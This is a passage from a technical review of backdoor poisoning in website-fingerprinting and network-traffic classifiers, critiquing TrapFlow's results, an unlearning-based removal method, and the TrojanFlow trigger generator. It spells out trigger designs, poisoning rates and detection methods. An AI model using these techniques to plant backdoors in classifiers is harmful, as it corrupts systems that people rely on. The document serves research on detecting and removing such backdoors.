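A backdoor should make the classifier output one chosen page. Accuracy can't measure this because it counts all wrong answers alike. Two classifiers that each identify 5% of triggered traces correctly have the same accuracy, even if one assigns the remaining 95% to the target page, as the poisoner intended, and the other spreads them evenly over many wrong pages.

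The main text of the TrapFlow paper does not report the share of triggered traces that the classifier assigns to the target page. RF's score of 4.7% implies that this share is at most about 95%, excluding visits to the target page itself, but sets no useful lower limit.

Even if a poisoned classifier assigned a high share of triggered traces to the target page, the result would need a control. A clean classifier might assign most traces with huge incoming bursts to whichever monitored page normally has the largest downloads. If the poisoner chose that page as the target, the classifier would seem to have a working backdoor before anyone had poisoned it. The experiment should therefore compare the target's share of the same triggered traces before and after poisoning.

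*Red Pill and Blue Pill* provides the closest thing to direct evidence by plotting DF's internal features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. Clean traces formed a separate cluster for each page, and many triggered traces lay near the cluster for page 6, the target. One would expect this from a backdoor, and it also suggests that the poisoned network still separates ordinary pages well. But the plots cover only one classifier and one target, come without a count of the traces, and don't include triggered traces in an unpoisoned network.

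Another plot is less convincing. Liang and colleagues trained a second, simpler classifier on the two-dimensional features to draw a boundary between clean traces of page 2 and triggered traces aimed at page 6. Most of the triggered traces fall on page 6's side, but this mainly shows that they differ from clean traces of page 2, as they probably would in an unpoisoned network too.

### Open-world results

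In the open-world test, RF's precision was 0.9958 and its recall 0.9804 without a defence. The heavy trigger reduced them to 0.0007 and 0.0005. With the light trigger, neither measure exceeded 0.12.

*Red Pill and Blue Pill* also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the classifiers. The average area was 0.00025 for the heavy trigger and 0.0031 for the light one, compared with 0.0060 for Tamaraw, 0.0061 for Palette and 0.20 for ALPaCA. All of these except ALPaCA's are so close to zero that their order hardly matters.

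RF's recall of 0.0005 is lower than a perfect backdoor should produce. If the target is one of the 95 monitored pages, about 1% of monitored visits are to that page. A backdoored classifier should still label these visits correctly, because the target is their true label, so recall should be about 0.01. The test may have left out visits to the target page, or RF may have classified many triggered traces as unmonitored. The unmonitored class contains 40,000 of the 135,000 traces, far more than any single page, and is meant to cover traffic that doesn't match a monitored page. RF could easily put traces with strange bursts there even without a backdoor.

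The observer ignores the visit if the classifier calls it unmonitored, but if the classifier outputs a monitored target page, the observer still flags the user, for the wrong page. Either outcome can produce precision and recall near zero.

### Bursts, cells and target pages

Liang and colleagues varied the number of bursts from one to nine. Accuracy fell as they added bursts but dropped little further after seven, so they chose seven. They also tried eleven cell budgets between 1,000 and 20,000, with seven bursts each. Larger triggers generally worked better, and the largest budget worked best, so the results don't show an optimal size. Evasion also grows with the number of dummy cells, so these results don't isolate the backdoor's effect.

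The effect of the poisoning rate is more informative, because evasion alone shouldn't depend on the rate. The rates tested ranged from 0.1% to 1.0%. Raising the rate had little effect on accuracy for triggers of fewer than 4,000 cells, but clearly lowered it for larger triggers, steadily for RF and more erratically for DF.

This supports part of the theory. Classifiers seem to learn something from poisoned traces when the trigger is large, but little when it is small. It also casts some doubt on the light trigger, whose low overhead is TrapFlow's main practical attraction. That trigger lies right at the 4,000-cell boundary, so much of its effect may come from evasion.

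Liang and colleagues estimated that the choice of target page usually changed accuracy by two to three points. That is small compared with the total drop, but not negligible compared with the 9 to 12 points that poisoning takes off accuracy beyond the effect of the trigger alone. For this test, they measured accuracy after each of training rounds 28 to 32. RF stayed near 6% for some targets, while DF varied between 4% and 7% for one of them.

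### What a poisoning rate of 1% means

The standard setting for TrapFlow is a poisoning rate of 1.0%. It could mean either of two very different amounts of tampering:

| Dataset and rate | If it is a share of the target page's training traces | If it is a share of all training traces |
|---|---|---|
| Sirinam and Juarez, 1.0% | 8 of 800 | 760 of 76,000 |
| Sirinam and Juarez, 0.1% | 0.8 of 800 | 76 of 76,000 |
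| DS-19, 1.0% | 0.8 of 80 | 80 of 8,000 |

All the poisoned traces come from the target page, so the 1.0% rate in the last column means altering 95% of that page's training traces in the first dataset and all of them in DS-19.

Liang and colleagues define the poisoning rate as the proportion of the target label's traces that are modified. Taken literally, this gives eight modified traces. But the lowest setting in their test would then modify less than one trace, as would the standard setting on DS-19 if they used it there with the same 80% split. Rounding up would make both one trace, and it's hard to believe that one correctly labeled trace would teach a network a trigger whose bursts vary between page loads.

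The larger reading avoids this problem and fits the theory better. With 760 of the target's 800 traces poisoned, DF has only 40 clean examples from which to learn the page's ordinary pattern, and the heavy trigger hides much of that pattern in the poisoned traces. Both would make DF more likely to rely on the trigger. The figure of 760 therefore seems more likely, although it contradicts the paper's definition.

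The difference matters most for an exit relay. If the observer used a new circuit for each of the 800 training visits, a relay that handled 1% of exit traffic would carry about eight of them and could easily alter those traces. The poisoner would have to control the exit on almost every circuit to alter 760, which almost no one could do. A web server could still alter that many, because every visit to its page goes through it.

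At the higher rate, the observer's classifier might also become worse at recognizing clean visits to the target page. Even if it missed all of them, overall accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point, because each page makes up 1/95 of the closed-world test.

### The stated overhead

The data overhead figures don't match the recordings. If 20,000 dummy cells are 73.7% of the real traffic, an average page load has about 27,000 real cells. The light trigger, which adds 4,000 dummy cells for an overhead of 14.7%, gives nearly the same number.

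More than 91% of Sirinam and Juarez's traces had no more than 5,000 cells. An average of 27,000 cells is implausible because the remaining traces would need about 264,000 cells each, or 135 megabytes per homepage.

The heavy trigger's 20,000 dummy cells would add 400% overhead to a page load of 5,000 cells, and more to a shorter one. The light trigger would add at least 80%. The heavy trigger's overhead would be far above Tamaraw's 143.4%, and the light trigger's would be about the same as FRONT's.

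One possible explanation, though only a guess, is the way Liang and colleagues calculate the average. They divide dummy packets by real packets and average over the entire dataset. If only the test traces, a tenth of the collection, carried the trigger, and a typical page load had 2,700 real cells, the dummies would amount to 74% of the real traffic in the whole collection, almost exactly the published figure. But a person whose visit carried the heavy trigger would receive more than seven dummy cells for every real one. Whatever the explanation, the published figure can't be the overhead of adding 20,000 cells to a typical trace in this dataset.

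### Comparing TrapFlow with other defences

The closed-world table also compares observers trained on different data. Tests of padding defences normally train the observer on protected traces from every monitored page. DF still identified 86.2% of FRONT's traces, which suggests that Liang and colleagues did this for the ordinary defences. Such a high score against that much padding would be very surprising from a classifier trained only on clean traffic, since TrapFlow's heavy trigger cut such a classifier's accuracy to 11.9%.

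TrapFlow's observer, by contrast, trains on triggered traces from the target page only. All other pages are clean during training and first carry the trigger in the test. The poisoner wants this, and it's a legitimate scenario to study, but it means the table tests FRONT, Palette and Tamaraw against a prepared observer and TrapFlow against an unprepared one. Even without poisoning, the RF classifier does worse on TrapFlow's trigger, at 17.1%, than on Palette, but this doesn't show that adding large bursts is a better defence than Palette.

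A fair test would train the observer on correctly labeled triggered traces from all 95 pages, but Liang and colleagues did not run one. They claim that retraining on triggered traffic from many pages would fail, but that doesn't follow when the labels are correct. They also point out that a backdoor, unlike evasion, changes the classifier's decision boundaries. This is true when all the triggered training traces come from one page, but it doesn't show what happens when they come from every page.

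An observer who knows the general design of the trigger could make triggered traces by adding bursts to clean recordings in software, as Liang and colleagues did. This answers the more reasonable objection they could raise, that the observer can't collect such traces if the poisoner leaves other pages clean during the crawl.

Such training would probably restore much of RF's accuracy. In the simulation, the trigger leaves the outgoing cells and their times unchanged, so half of RF's input stays the same. Other random padding barely affects RF after training. It still identified 96.8% of traces under FRONT and 95.2% under ALPaCA. TrapFlow's larger bursts might reduce accuracy more, and DF could remain less accurate because the dummies push real cells out of its input. An experiment is needed to measure how much protection would remain.

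Palette and Tamaraw are meant to protect visits to every page, but TrapFlow can't protect visits to its target page, because the trigger makes the classifier output that page, which is the correct answer for those visits. This matters a great deal to the target page's visitors, but it hardly affects average accuracy because the target is only one of 95 pages.

TrapFlow's lead over Palette is also smaller on DS-19. Palette cut the accuracy of DF to 5.2%, Tik-Tok to 6.2% and Var-CNN to 5.4%, while TrapFlow's light trigger cut them to 4.9%, 6.1% and 6.3%. Only RF differed greatly, at 15.5% under Palette and 7.2% under TrapFlow. Palette's reported overhead was higher, at 59.4% extra data and 17.4% extra time. Still, near-equal accuracy on three of the four classifiers is not strong evidence for TrapFlow, because its observer had much less relevant training data.

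### A second experiment, with false labels

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the other poisoning experiment on website traces in *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack*, a study of how to clean a poisoned classifier. They used part of Rimmer and colleagues' data, with 100 sites and 2,500 traces per site. They poisoned 3,000 of the 250,000 traces (1.2%) and gave each the wrong label.

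The experiment is not a replication of TrapFlow. Its stated threat is a web server that adds triggers while the observer collects traffic. With false labels, though, the experiment better represents someone who tampers with a shared dataset or trains the classifier for the observer.

They tested DF, Triplet Fingerprinting and AWF, and averaged each result over three runs:

| Classifier | Closed world: poisoned set (%) | Closed world: clean set (%) | Closed world: test set (%) | Open world: test set (%) |
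|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF | 3.84 | 99.34 | 12.40 | 4.10 |
| Triplet Fingerprinting | 1.86 | 99.15 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| AWF | 8.02 | 96.56 | 44.72 | 39.22 |

Yuan and colleagues appear to have measured the accuracies in the first two columns on the traces used for training. They describe dividing the dataset into a poisoned part and a clean part, training on the mixture, and then testing on both parts and on a separate test set. Accuracy is normal on clean traces and almost zero on triggered ones, as expected of a backdoor. But a network that had only memorised 3,000 wrong labels would also score close to zero on the poisoned part, even if it had learned nothing general about the trigger.

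The test set gives a better indication. Yuan and colleagues describe it as a mixture of clean and triggered traces, but Triplet Fingerprinting scored only 0.52%, so nearly all of the traces probably carried the trigger. If 10% had been clean, a classifier that gets 99% of clean traces right would have scored at least 9 or 10%. If all three classifiers had the same test set, AWF correctly identified about 44% of new triggered traces, compared with 8% in the poisoned set, so much of its apparent backdoor looks like memorisation. DF and Triplet Fingerprinting also did badly on the new traces, so for those two the trigger clearly had a general effect.

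It is again uncertain whether that effect was a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues count a triggered trace as correct if the classifier outputs the trace's original site, and as an error otherwise. They don't count how often the classifier outputs the label that the poisoner planted. They also don't test the trigger on a classifier trained only on clean data, so evasion could explain some of the low scores, as it does for TrapFlow.

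Other research groups have paid little attention to the idea. The 2026 update of the survey by Cui and colleagues lists 26 representative defences against website fingerprinting, and none of them uses a backdoor. An independent group could resolve much of the uncertainty about TrapFlow by repeating the experiments on the same public recordings and reporting the number of poisoned traces, the share of triggered traces assigned to the target before and after poisoning, and the accuracy of an observer who has trained on triggered traces from every page.

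## Detecting and removing backdoors in website classifiers

An observer who suspects poisoning can remove suspicious traces before training or repair the classifier afterwards. Liang and colleagues tried simple versions of both against TrapFlow, with little success. Yuan and colleagues report much better results with a repair method designed for website classifiers, but tested it on a different kind of poisoning.

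### Four countermeasures against TrapFlow

Liang and colleagues assume that the observer knows a good deal about the attack. In the random removal test, the observer knows that the trigger has 20,000 cells in seven bursts, but not where the bursts are. The observer picks seven random positions in each training trace, deletes 2,857 incoming cells at each one, and trains the classifier as usual.

In the filtering test, the observer trains a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns the boundary of the normal data and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. The observer discards the anomalies and trains the classifier on the rest.

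The other two countermeasures change only the training. The first extends it from 30 rounds to 50, in case the classifier has not yet learned the clean traces well enough. The second, clean fine-tuning, trains the poisoned classifier for 20 more rounds on a small set of clean traces (10% in the published example), at half the original learning rate.

The table gives accuracy on traces with the heavy trigger. The dynamic trigger is the practical version of TrapFlow, and the aligned trigger is the variant that imitates the target page's burst statistics.

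| Countermeasure | RF, dynamic (%) | DF, dynamic (%) | Tik-Tok, dynamic (%) | RF, aligned (%) | DF, aligned (%) | Tik-Tok, aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Random removal | 8.7 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 14.3 | 7.2 |
| One-class SVM filter | 2.3 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 50 training rounds | 0.3 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 22.1 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

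Random removal helped DF by about ten points and the other two classifiers by two or three. If applied as described, it would also ruin much of the training data, because most of Sirinam and Juarez's recordings are so short that deleting 20,000 incoming cells would leave none. An observer who knew that much about the trigger could instead look for very long runs of incoming cells and shorten only those. The comparison also omits accuracy on ordinary traffic after each countermeasure, so it's unclear how much accuracy the observer loses with random removal.

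The SVM filter seems to have missed most of the poisoned traces. If it had removed them all, RF and DF would have identified 12 to 17% of triggered traces, as clean versions of them do. After filtering, they identified about 2%. The filter's failure is surprising because a trace with 20,000 extra cells should be easy to spot.

The poisoning rate may explain the filter's result. The 1% rate probably means that 760 of the target page's 800 training traces carry the trigger, which would make triggered traces the norm for that page. A filter that examined each page separately would then discard the 40 clean traces and keep the poisoned ones. A filter that examined all pages together should do better, since only 1% of the whole collection carries the trigger. In the main text, Liang and colleagues say only that the filter follows the majority, which fits either design. An observer who logged which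 cells the Tor client discards could identify the triggered traces without an SVM.

Longer training made RF and DF less accurate. Extra rounds allow a network to fit the poisoned traces more closely, which would strengthen a backdoor. They might also make any classifier more sensitive to unfamiliar bursts. Training a clean classifier for 50 rounds would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from this sensitivity.

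Fine-tuning worked best against the dynamic trigger. Liang and colleagues explain that the classifier can unlearn a trigger that has little to do with any page's real traffic without losing accuracy on clean traces. In response, they designed the aligned trigger, whose bursts resemble the target page's own, so a classifier that stopped relying on them would also become worse at recognizing the target. They compare this to BadCLIP, an earlier backdoor for models that link images and text, which also ties the trigger to features of the target so that it survives later correction.

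The static trigger also resisted fine-tuning, with accuracies between 8.4% and 8.8%. The dynamic trigger was more resilient than the static one to random removal and longer training, but not to fine-tuning, the most important countermeasure. Liang and colleagues nevertheless describe the dynamic trigger as the more resilient of the two.

### What a perfect repair would achieve

Even removing the backdoor completely would leave most triggered traffic unidentified, because the trigger also misleads clean models. Clean versions of RF, DF and Tik-Tok identify only 17.1%, 11.9% and 15.2% of triggered traces, respectively. These figures probably refer to the static version of the trigger, since Liang and colleagues print them beside its results.

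If so, they give a rough ceiling on the scores that removing the static backdoor could restore. Fine-tuning raised RF from 4.7% to 8.4%, DF from 2.8% to 8.6% and Tik-Tok from 3.4% to 8.8%. By that measure, fine-tuning removed part of the backdoor, achieving 30% of the possible gain for RF, 64% for DF and 46% for Tik-Tok.

The results for the dynamic trigger are harder to explain, because all three fine-tuned classifiers did better than the clean ones. DF reached 28.5%, more than twice its clean score. The dynamic trigger may be worse than the static trigger at misleading a clean classifier. Or the poisoned classifier may have learned something useful from the triggered training traces, such as how to recognize a page with large bursts, and kept that ability after fine-tuning. Testing the dynamic trigger on clean classifiers would help to distinguish these explanations.

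The results for the aligned trigger also lack a clean classifier for comparison. This trigger makes other pages look like the target, so it should mislead a clean classifier too, perhaps more than the ordinary trigger does. Liang and colleagues interpret the 9 to 10% accuracy after fine-tuning as a sign that the backdoor is hard to remove, but if a clean classifier also scored 9 to 10%, fine-tuning would have removed the backdoor completely.

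Training on clean traces can weaken the false link between the trigger and the target page, but it can't teach the classifier to recognize other pages when dummy cells hide much of their traffic pattern.

An observer with enough clean traces may not need the poisoned classifier. If 10% refers to the training set of 76,000, the observer has 7,600 clean traces, or 80 per page. That is nearly as many as Var-CNN needed for high accuracy, so the observer could train a good classifier without a backdoor from scratch.

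### Finding the poisoned traces

Yuan and colleagues use machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain training data. Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy, so that a company could remove one person's data from a model without retraining it. To use it against poisoning, the observer first has to identify which traces to remove.

The method starts from a set of test traces that the observer already knows to carry the trigger. It estimates how much each training trace contributed to the classifier's output on them, using influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to machine learning in 2017. Yuan and colleagues describe the score only in words. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, give a formula for image classifiers, which, apart from its sign, is

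I(z, t) = g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

In this formula, z is a training example and t is a test example with the label that the classifier gave it. The vectors g(z) and g(t) contain the derivatives of the loss on each example with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The score estimates how much the loss on t would fall if z counted slightly more in training. A high positive score therefore means that z supports the classifier's output on t. (Li and colleagues put a minus sign in front, which makes supportive examples negative, although they describe them as having high scores.)

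Large networks have far too many weights for H⁻¹ to be calculated exactly, so researchers approximate it. The approximate scores don't separate poisoned examples from clean ones very well. Li and colleagues tested a standard approximation, EK-FAC, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They added a BadNets-style patch to 500 of the 50,000 training images and changed the labels of those 500. EK-FAC found 67.1% of the poisoned images, but only 2.8% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

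To improve on this, Yuan and colleagues calculate each score twice. After the first calculation they alter the known triggered traces by inserting cells, splitting or merging runs of cells, or reversing directions, and give each altered trace a random website label. They expect these changes to affect the scores of poisoned training traces much more than those of clean ones. If S is a training trace's score on the known triggered traces and S′ is its score on the altered versions, they calculate

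diff = S / S′ − 1

and mark the training trace as poisoned if diff exceeds a threshold.

An invented example shows how this works and where it can go wrong. Suppose the threshold is 2:

| Training trace | S | S′ | S / S′ − 1 | S′ − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned trace A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 7 | −0.70 |
| Poisoned trace B | 0.80 | −0.40 | −3 | −1.20 |
| Clean trace C | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
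| Clean trace D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 4 | −0.008 |

The rule correctly flags trace A and keeps trace C. But the ratio turns negative when the score changes sign, so the rule misses trace B, whose score changed even more than A's. Dividing by a number close to zero also makes a tiny change look large, so the rule flags trace D, which had almost no influence in either calculation.

Trace B is probably the typical case. Suppose the poisoned classifier gives the target page a probability of 0.9 on both a triggered test trace and a poisoned training trace labeled as the target. The derivative of each loss with respect to the network's raw score for the target is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the product of the two is 0.01. When the observer relabels the test trace as another page, the derivative of its loss becomes 0.9 and the product becomes −0.09. The poisoned training trace supported the old label, so it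 now counts against the new one. A full influence score combines many such products, but its sign would be likely to change too. Ignoring the signs wouldn't fix the ratio either, because the product is also nine times larger in magnitude.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using the difference S′ − S, which is strongly negative for both poisoned traces in the invented example. They repeat the comparison with several random alterations and flag a training image only if its score falls sharply under nearly all of them.

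In the CIFAR-10 test with the BadNets patch, this method found 99.1% of the poisoned images and raised precision to 17.6%. That is a large improvement, but the method still flagged about 2,800 images to find about 500, so roughly 2,300 of the flagged images were clean. Relabeling alone found 97.5% of the poisoned images at a precision of 4.0%, so altering the images as well mainly reduced false alarms.

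Yuan and colleagues don't report precision or recall for their detection step, so readers can't tell how well the ratio worked. They also leave out the threshold. Their good final results suggest that the software differs from the published formula, or that the rest of the method works even with a poor list of suspects.

The published pseudocode adds another uncertainty because it differs from the formula. The formula compares each training trace with the known triggered traces as a group, but the pseudocode compares it with each known trace separately and flags it if any comparison exceeds the threshold. With 300 known traces, this could produce many false alarms. If a clean trace had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold in each comparison, and the comparisons were independent, it would have about a 95% chance of being flagged.

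Yuan and colleagues probably didn't run it that way. The pseudocode also alters the test trace anew for every comparison, or up to 75 million times for a collection of 250,000 traces. Processing that many altered traces as fast as Sirinam and Juarez trained DF would take more than a day, but the whole method reportedly ran in about five minutes.

### Damping the weights

Once the observer has a list of suspect traces, the simplest way to clean the classifier is to delete them from the training data and retrain. Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights of the existing network. They look for weights that matter a lot for the suspect traces but little for the rest, on the theory that a network stores unusual examples partly in specialized weights.

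They measure importance with Fisher information, which indicates how sensitive the network's output is to each weight. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) gives the usual simplified formula. For a weight θᵢ and a set of traces D, it is

Fᵢ(D) = (1/|D|) Σ (∂L(x, y) / ∂θᵢ)², summed over the traces x with labels y in D.

L(x, y) is the loss on one trace. A weight has a high Fisher value for D if small changes to it strongly affect the loss on the traces in D. Squaring the derivatives keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling out.

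Yuan and colleagues calculate this for the suspect traces and for the retained ones. They select the K weights that are most specific to the suspects and shrink them according to the gap in importance, but don't give the value of K or the formula for the shrinking. The approach closely resembles an earlier method that they cite, by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*. That method changes a weight only if

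Fᵢ(suspects) > α Fᵢ(all training data),

and then multiplies it by

β = min(λ Fᵢ(all training data) / Fᵢ(suspects), 1).

α determines how specialized a weight must be before the method changes it, and λ determines how strongly it is shrunk. The upper limit of 1 prevents a large λ from making weights grow. Foster and colleagues compare against the whole training set, rather than only the retained part, so that they can calculate its Fisher values once and then delete the data. This choice makes little difference when the suspect examples are a small share of the total.

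Here is another invented example, with α = 5 and λ = 1:

| Weight | Old value | F on suspects | F on all data | Ratio | β | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | not applied | 1.10 |

Weight 1 matters almost exclusively for the suspects, so the method shrinks it nearly to zero. Weight 2 is less specific to them, so it keeps a sixth of its value. Weight 3 matters a great deal for the suspects but almost as much for everything else, so the method leaves it unchanged. Setting selected weights to zero would be simpler, but it would treat weights 1 and 2 alike.

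The method depends on an accurate list of suspected traces. If the list includes many clean traces, some weights that look specialized will be ones the classifier needs for ordinary pages. Li and colleagues had this problem when they applied several unlearning methods to the images their detector had flagged. Foster and colleagues' damping removed the backdoors, but because of the false alarms it also considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. Retraining from scratch and continuing to train on the retained images both worked better.

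### The results on website traces

In their experiment with 3,000 poisoned training traces, Yuan and colleagues gave their method 300 test traces known to contain the trigger. They compared it with the DF, AWF and Triplet Fingerprinting classifiers, which had no backdoor removal. The open-world collection has about 400,000 traces with 200 labels. A triggered trace again counts as correctly classified if it is assigned to its original site.

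| Classifier | Poisoned traces (%) | Clean traces (%) | Test traces (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With unlearning, closed world | 87.03 | 96.26 | 83.24 | 298 |
| DF, closed world | 3.84 | 99.34 | 12.40 | 715 |
| With unlearning, open world | 83.80 | 94.82 | 79.48 | 434 |
| DF, open world | 0.94 | 98.87 | 4.10 | 1,143 |
| AWF, open world | 4.84 | 96.06 | 39.22 | 1,054 |
| Triplet Fingerprinting, open world | 0.54 | 98.02 | 0.78 | 1,448 |

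Only the cleaned classifier identifies most triggered traces, but it makes more mistakes on clean traces, with a closed-world error rate of 3.74% compared with 0.66% for DF. The open-world results don't include precision or recall, so they don't show how often the cleaned classifier wrongly flags visits to unmonitored sites.

In both worlds, the cleaned classifier is less accurate on the test set than on either the poisoned or the clean traces. Accuracy on a mixture of the two should lie in between, so this is another sign that the first two columns come from the training data. The heading for the poisoned-trace metric also describes it as accuracy on the training dataset.

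Yuan and colleagues' formal definitions include a test set in which every trace carries the trigger, which would fit Triplet Fingerprinting's very low scores. If they used that set, the 83.24% is the most useful figure in the table because it shows how well the cleaned classifier handles new triggered traffic. But the study would then have no result for new clean traffic, and the 96.26% on training traces probably overstates how well the classifier would do on it.

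Yuan and colleagues also tested two simplified versions of the method, this time with 2,500 poisoned traces. One version skips selecting weights and damps almost all of them, and the other sets the selected weights to zero.

| Version | Closed: poisoned (%) | Closed: clean (%) | Closed: test (%) | Open: poisoned (%) | Open: clean (%) | Open: test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.83 | 95.85 | 83.02 | 83.88 | 94.98 | 79.93 |
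| Selected weights set to zero | 82.32 | 94.28 | 79.24 | 67.12 | 91.73 | 65.61 |
| Almost all weights damped | 72.36 | 90.01 | 70.12 | 26.24 | 69.48 | 26.17 |

Selecting the weights matters most, especially in the open world, where damping nearly all of them also lowered performance on clean traces by 25 points. Gradual damping is clearly better than zeroing there too. However, these tests don't cover the detection step. Yuan and colleagues knew which 3,000 traces they had poisoned, so they could have run the damping step with the true list or a random one and measured how much the result depended on finding the right traces.

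### How much of the improvement comes from unlearning

The study doesn't report how the method's own network performed on triggered traces before the damping, and its description of the experiments doesn't identify that network. The rise from 3.84% to 87.03% compares DF with a different system. Even without cleaning, AWF did far better on the test traces than DF or Triplet Fingerprinting, so some of the improvement could come from a less vulnerable network.

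The running times also suggest that the network differs from DF. Unlearning adds work after training, so a cleaned version of DF could not finish sooner than DF. Yet the whole method, including the initial training, took 298 seconds, while DF took 715. The ablation tests report about 11 seconds in the closed world and 18 in the open world, but these times seem to cover only the damping step. The claimed speed-up of two to three times must therefore come mostly from a network that trains faster, or from less training.

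These times also weaken the case for unlearning. Its main attraction is that it avoids retraining, which matters for a model that takes weeks to train, but DF took about 12 minutes in these experiments. An observer who had already found the poisoned traces could delete them and retrain in about that time. Yuan and colleagues don't report the results of doing so, although researchers usually judge unlearning against a model retrained without the poisoned traces. That comparison would also show how much the damping reduces accuracy.

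Li and colleagues did include this baseline in their image experiments. Retraining without the images their detector flagged reduced the success rate of all three attacks to below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. For classifiers as small as those used in website fingerprinting, the difficult part is finding the poisoned traces, which Yuan and colleagues measured least.

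### Where the 300 known traces come from

Yuan and colleagues describe 300 triggered test traces as a small number, but they would be hard to obtain. The observer doesn't know which pages other people are visiting, so can't tell which of the classifier's answers about their traffic are wrong. To find triggered traces, the observer would have to make test visits through the poisoner's server or relay while the trigger was active, and then work out that the errors came from a trigger rather than a redesigned page or a slow connection.

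Yuan and colleagues' method may not need as many as 300 known triggered examples. Li and colleagues' method requires only one. In one of their tests, on larger images with a BadNets patch, precision was 49.0% with one example, 66.7% with five and 67.2% with ten. Yuan and colleagues don't report how their method performs with fewer than 300, which would have helped show whether it is practical.

An observer who did have 300 triggered traces labeled with the correct pages could also compare them with clean loads of the same pages to work out what the trigger looks like, then search the training data for it. Another option would be to train on clean recordings with similar bursts added, which for TrapFlow would be more promising than unlearning.

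### Correct and false labels

Yuan and colleagues cite the first version of the TrapFlow paper as the source of the threat, but their use of false labels affects almost every part of the result.

When trained on false labels, the classifier learns to assign triggered traces of one site to another. Unlearning can remove this mistake, and the 83.24% test accuracy suggests that the original site is still recognizable afterward. Damping only shrinks weights, so it probably didn't teach the network to recognize sites despite the trigger. The trigger therefore probably hides little of the page, although Yuan and colleagues don't describe its size or shape. TrapFlow's heavy trigger hides much more, as the low scores of clean classifiers show, so removing the backdoor would help far less.

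Yuan and colleagues mainly measure how many poisoned training traces the classifier assigns to their original site. This measure would also be useless if the poisoned traces were correctly labeled, as they are in TrapFlow. Those traces are genuine loads of the target page, so even a fully backdoored classifier would get nearly all of them right before any cleaning. The observer would instead have to measure accuracy on triggered traces of other pages.

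Damping could also do more harm in this case. The suspect traces would all come from the target page, so many of the weights that matter to them would also help recognize that page. The trigger and the page's own pattern may share weights, particularly if the trigger imitates the page. Deleting the suspect traces and retraining could also make the page harder to recognize. If 760 of the target's 800 traces were poisoned, only 40 would remain, and the observer would need to collect more by a route that the poisoner couldn't alter.

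It's also uncertain whether influence scores would find correctly labeled poison. Li and colleagues tested one attack of this type, Witches' Brew, which alters training images almost invisibly and keeps their labels. On CIFAR-10, their method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, compared with 99.1% for the BadNets patch. Retraining without the flagged images still stopped the attack completely, while removing only the poisoned images the method had missed had no effect, so a small share of the poison apparently accounted for the attack's success. But TrapFlow, unlike Witches' Brew, uses the same pattern in training and in use, so its poisoned traces might be easier to find, or the observer might have to remove many more of them to stop the attack.

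## Backdoor experiments on other network-traffic classifiers

Researchers have also planted backdoors in classifiers that recognize applications or detect malicious traffic. Most of these experiments report how much triggered traffic the classifier assigns to the target class, which the main TrapFlow results omit. Together, the experiments cover more ways of finding and removing a backdoor than the work on website classifiers does.

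The comparison has limits. An intrusion detector usually has only two classes, benign and malicious, and most of its training data is benign. Poisoning 1% of the data therefore alters about 1% of the benign class, whereas in a set of 95 web pages it alters 95% of the target page's traces. Intrusion detectors also tend to use summary statistics, such as the number of bytes a computer sends in 30 seconds, while most website classifiers learn from the sequence of cells. Poisoning an intrusion detector is also usually easier, because someone who runs malware on a computer can produce training traffic there and later add the trigger to the malware's own connections. The poisoner Liang and colleagues consider must alter other people's traffic.

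### When the poisoner supplies the classifier

In *TrojanFlow*, the poisoner trains the classifier and hands it to a victim, who checks its accuracy on ordinary traffic before using it. The classifier identifies applications from the sizes of 256 consecutive packets. A second network, the trigger generator, reads the sizes of those packets and the 256 before them, and decides how many bytes to add to each. If x is the list of packet sizes and m the list of added bytes, the altered traffic is

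x̂ = min(x + m, 1514),

where 1,514 bytes is the largest packet allowed. The generator can't shrink packets, because that would destroy data.

Training alternates between the two networks. The classifier learns from a batch that mixes clean traffic with triggered traffic labeled as the target. Then the generator adjusts its output to minimise

L + λ‖m‖,

where L is the classifier's loss on that batch, ‖m‖ is the size of the trigger and λ sets how strongly training penalizes a large one. The classifier becomes sensitive to the trigger while the generator finds the smallest changes that still work. Training uses randomly chosen segments of the traffic, since the victim may start recording anywhere, and this favours a trigger that covers the whole flow.

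The test used ISCXVPN2016, a public collection of traffic from applications such as Netflix, Skype and Facebook chat, with 1,000 samples from each of ten applications. The researchers trained on three quarters of the samples. They added the trigger to 20% of the training samples from the nine applications other than the target and labeled them as the target application. This produced about 1,350 poisoned samples, compared with 750 genuine samples of the target. They also adapted two triggers from image research. One adds a sine wave to the packet sizes, and the other, based on BadNets, raises the last 16 packets to the maximum size.

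| Trigger | Clean accuracy, convolutional (%) | Attack success, convolutional (%) | Clean accuracy, recurrent (%) | Attack success, recurrent (%) | Data overhead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanFlow | 97.6 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 0.02 |
| Sine wave | 94.7 | 62.1 | 91.8 | 55.5 | 40.6 |
| Fixed spike | 96.6 | 12.2 | 95.2 | 11.8 | 9.2 |

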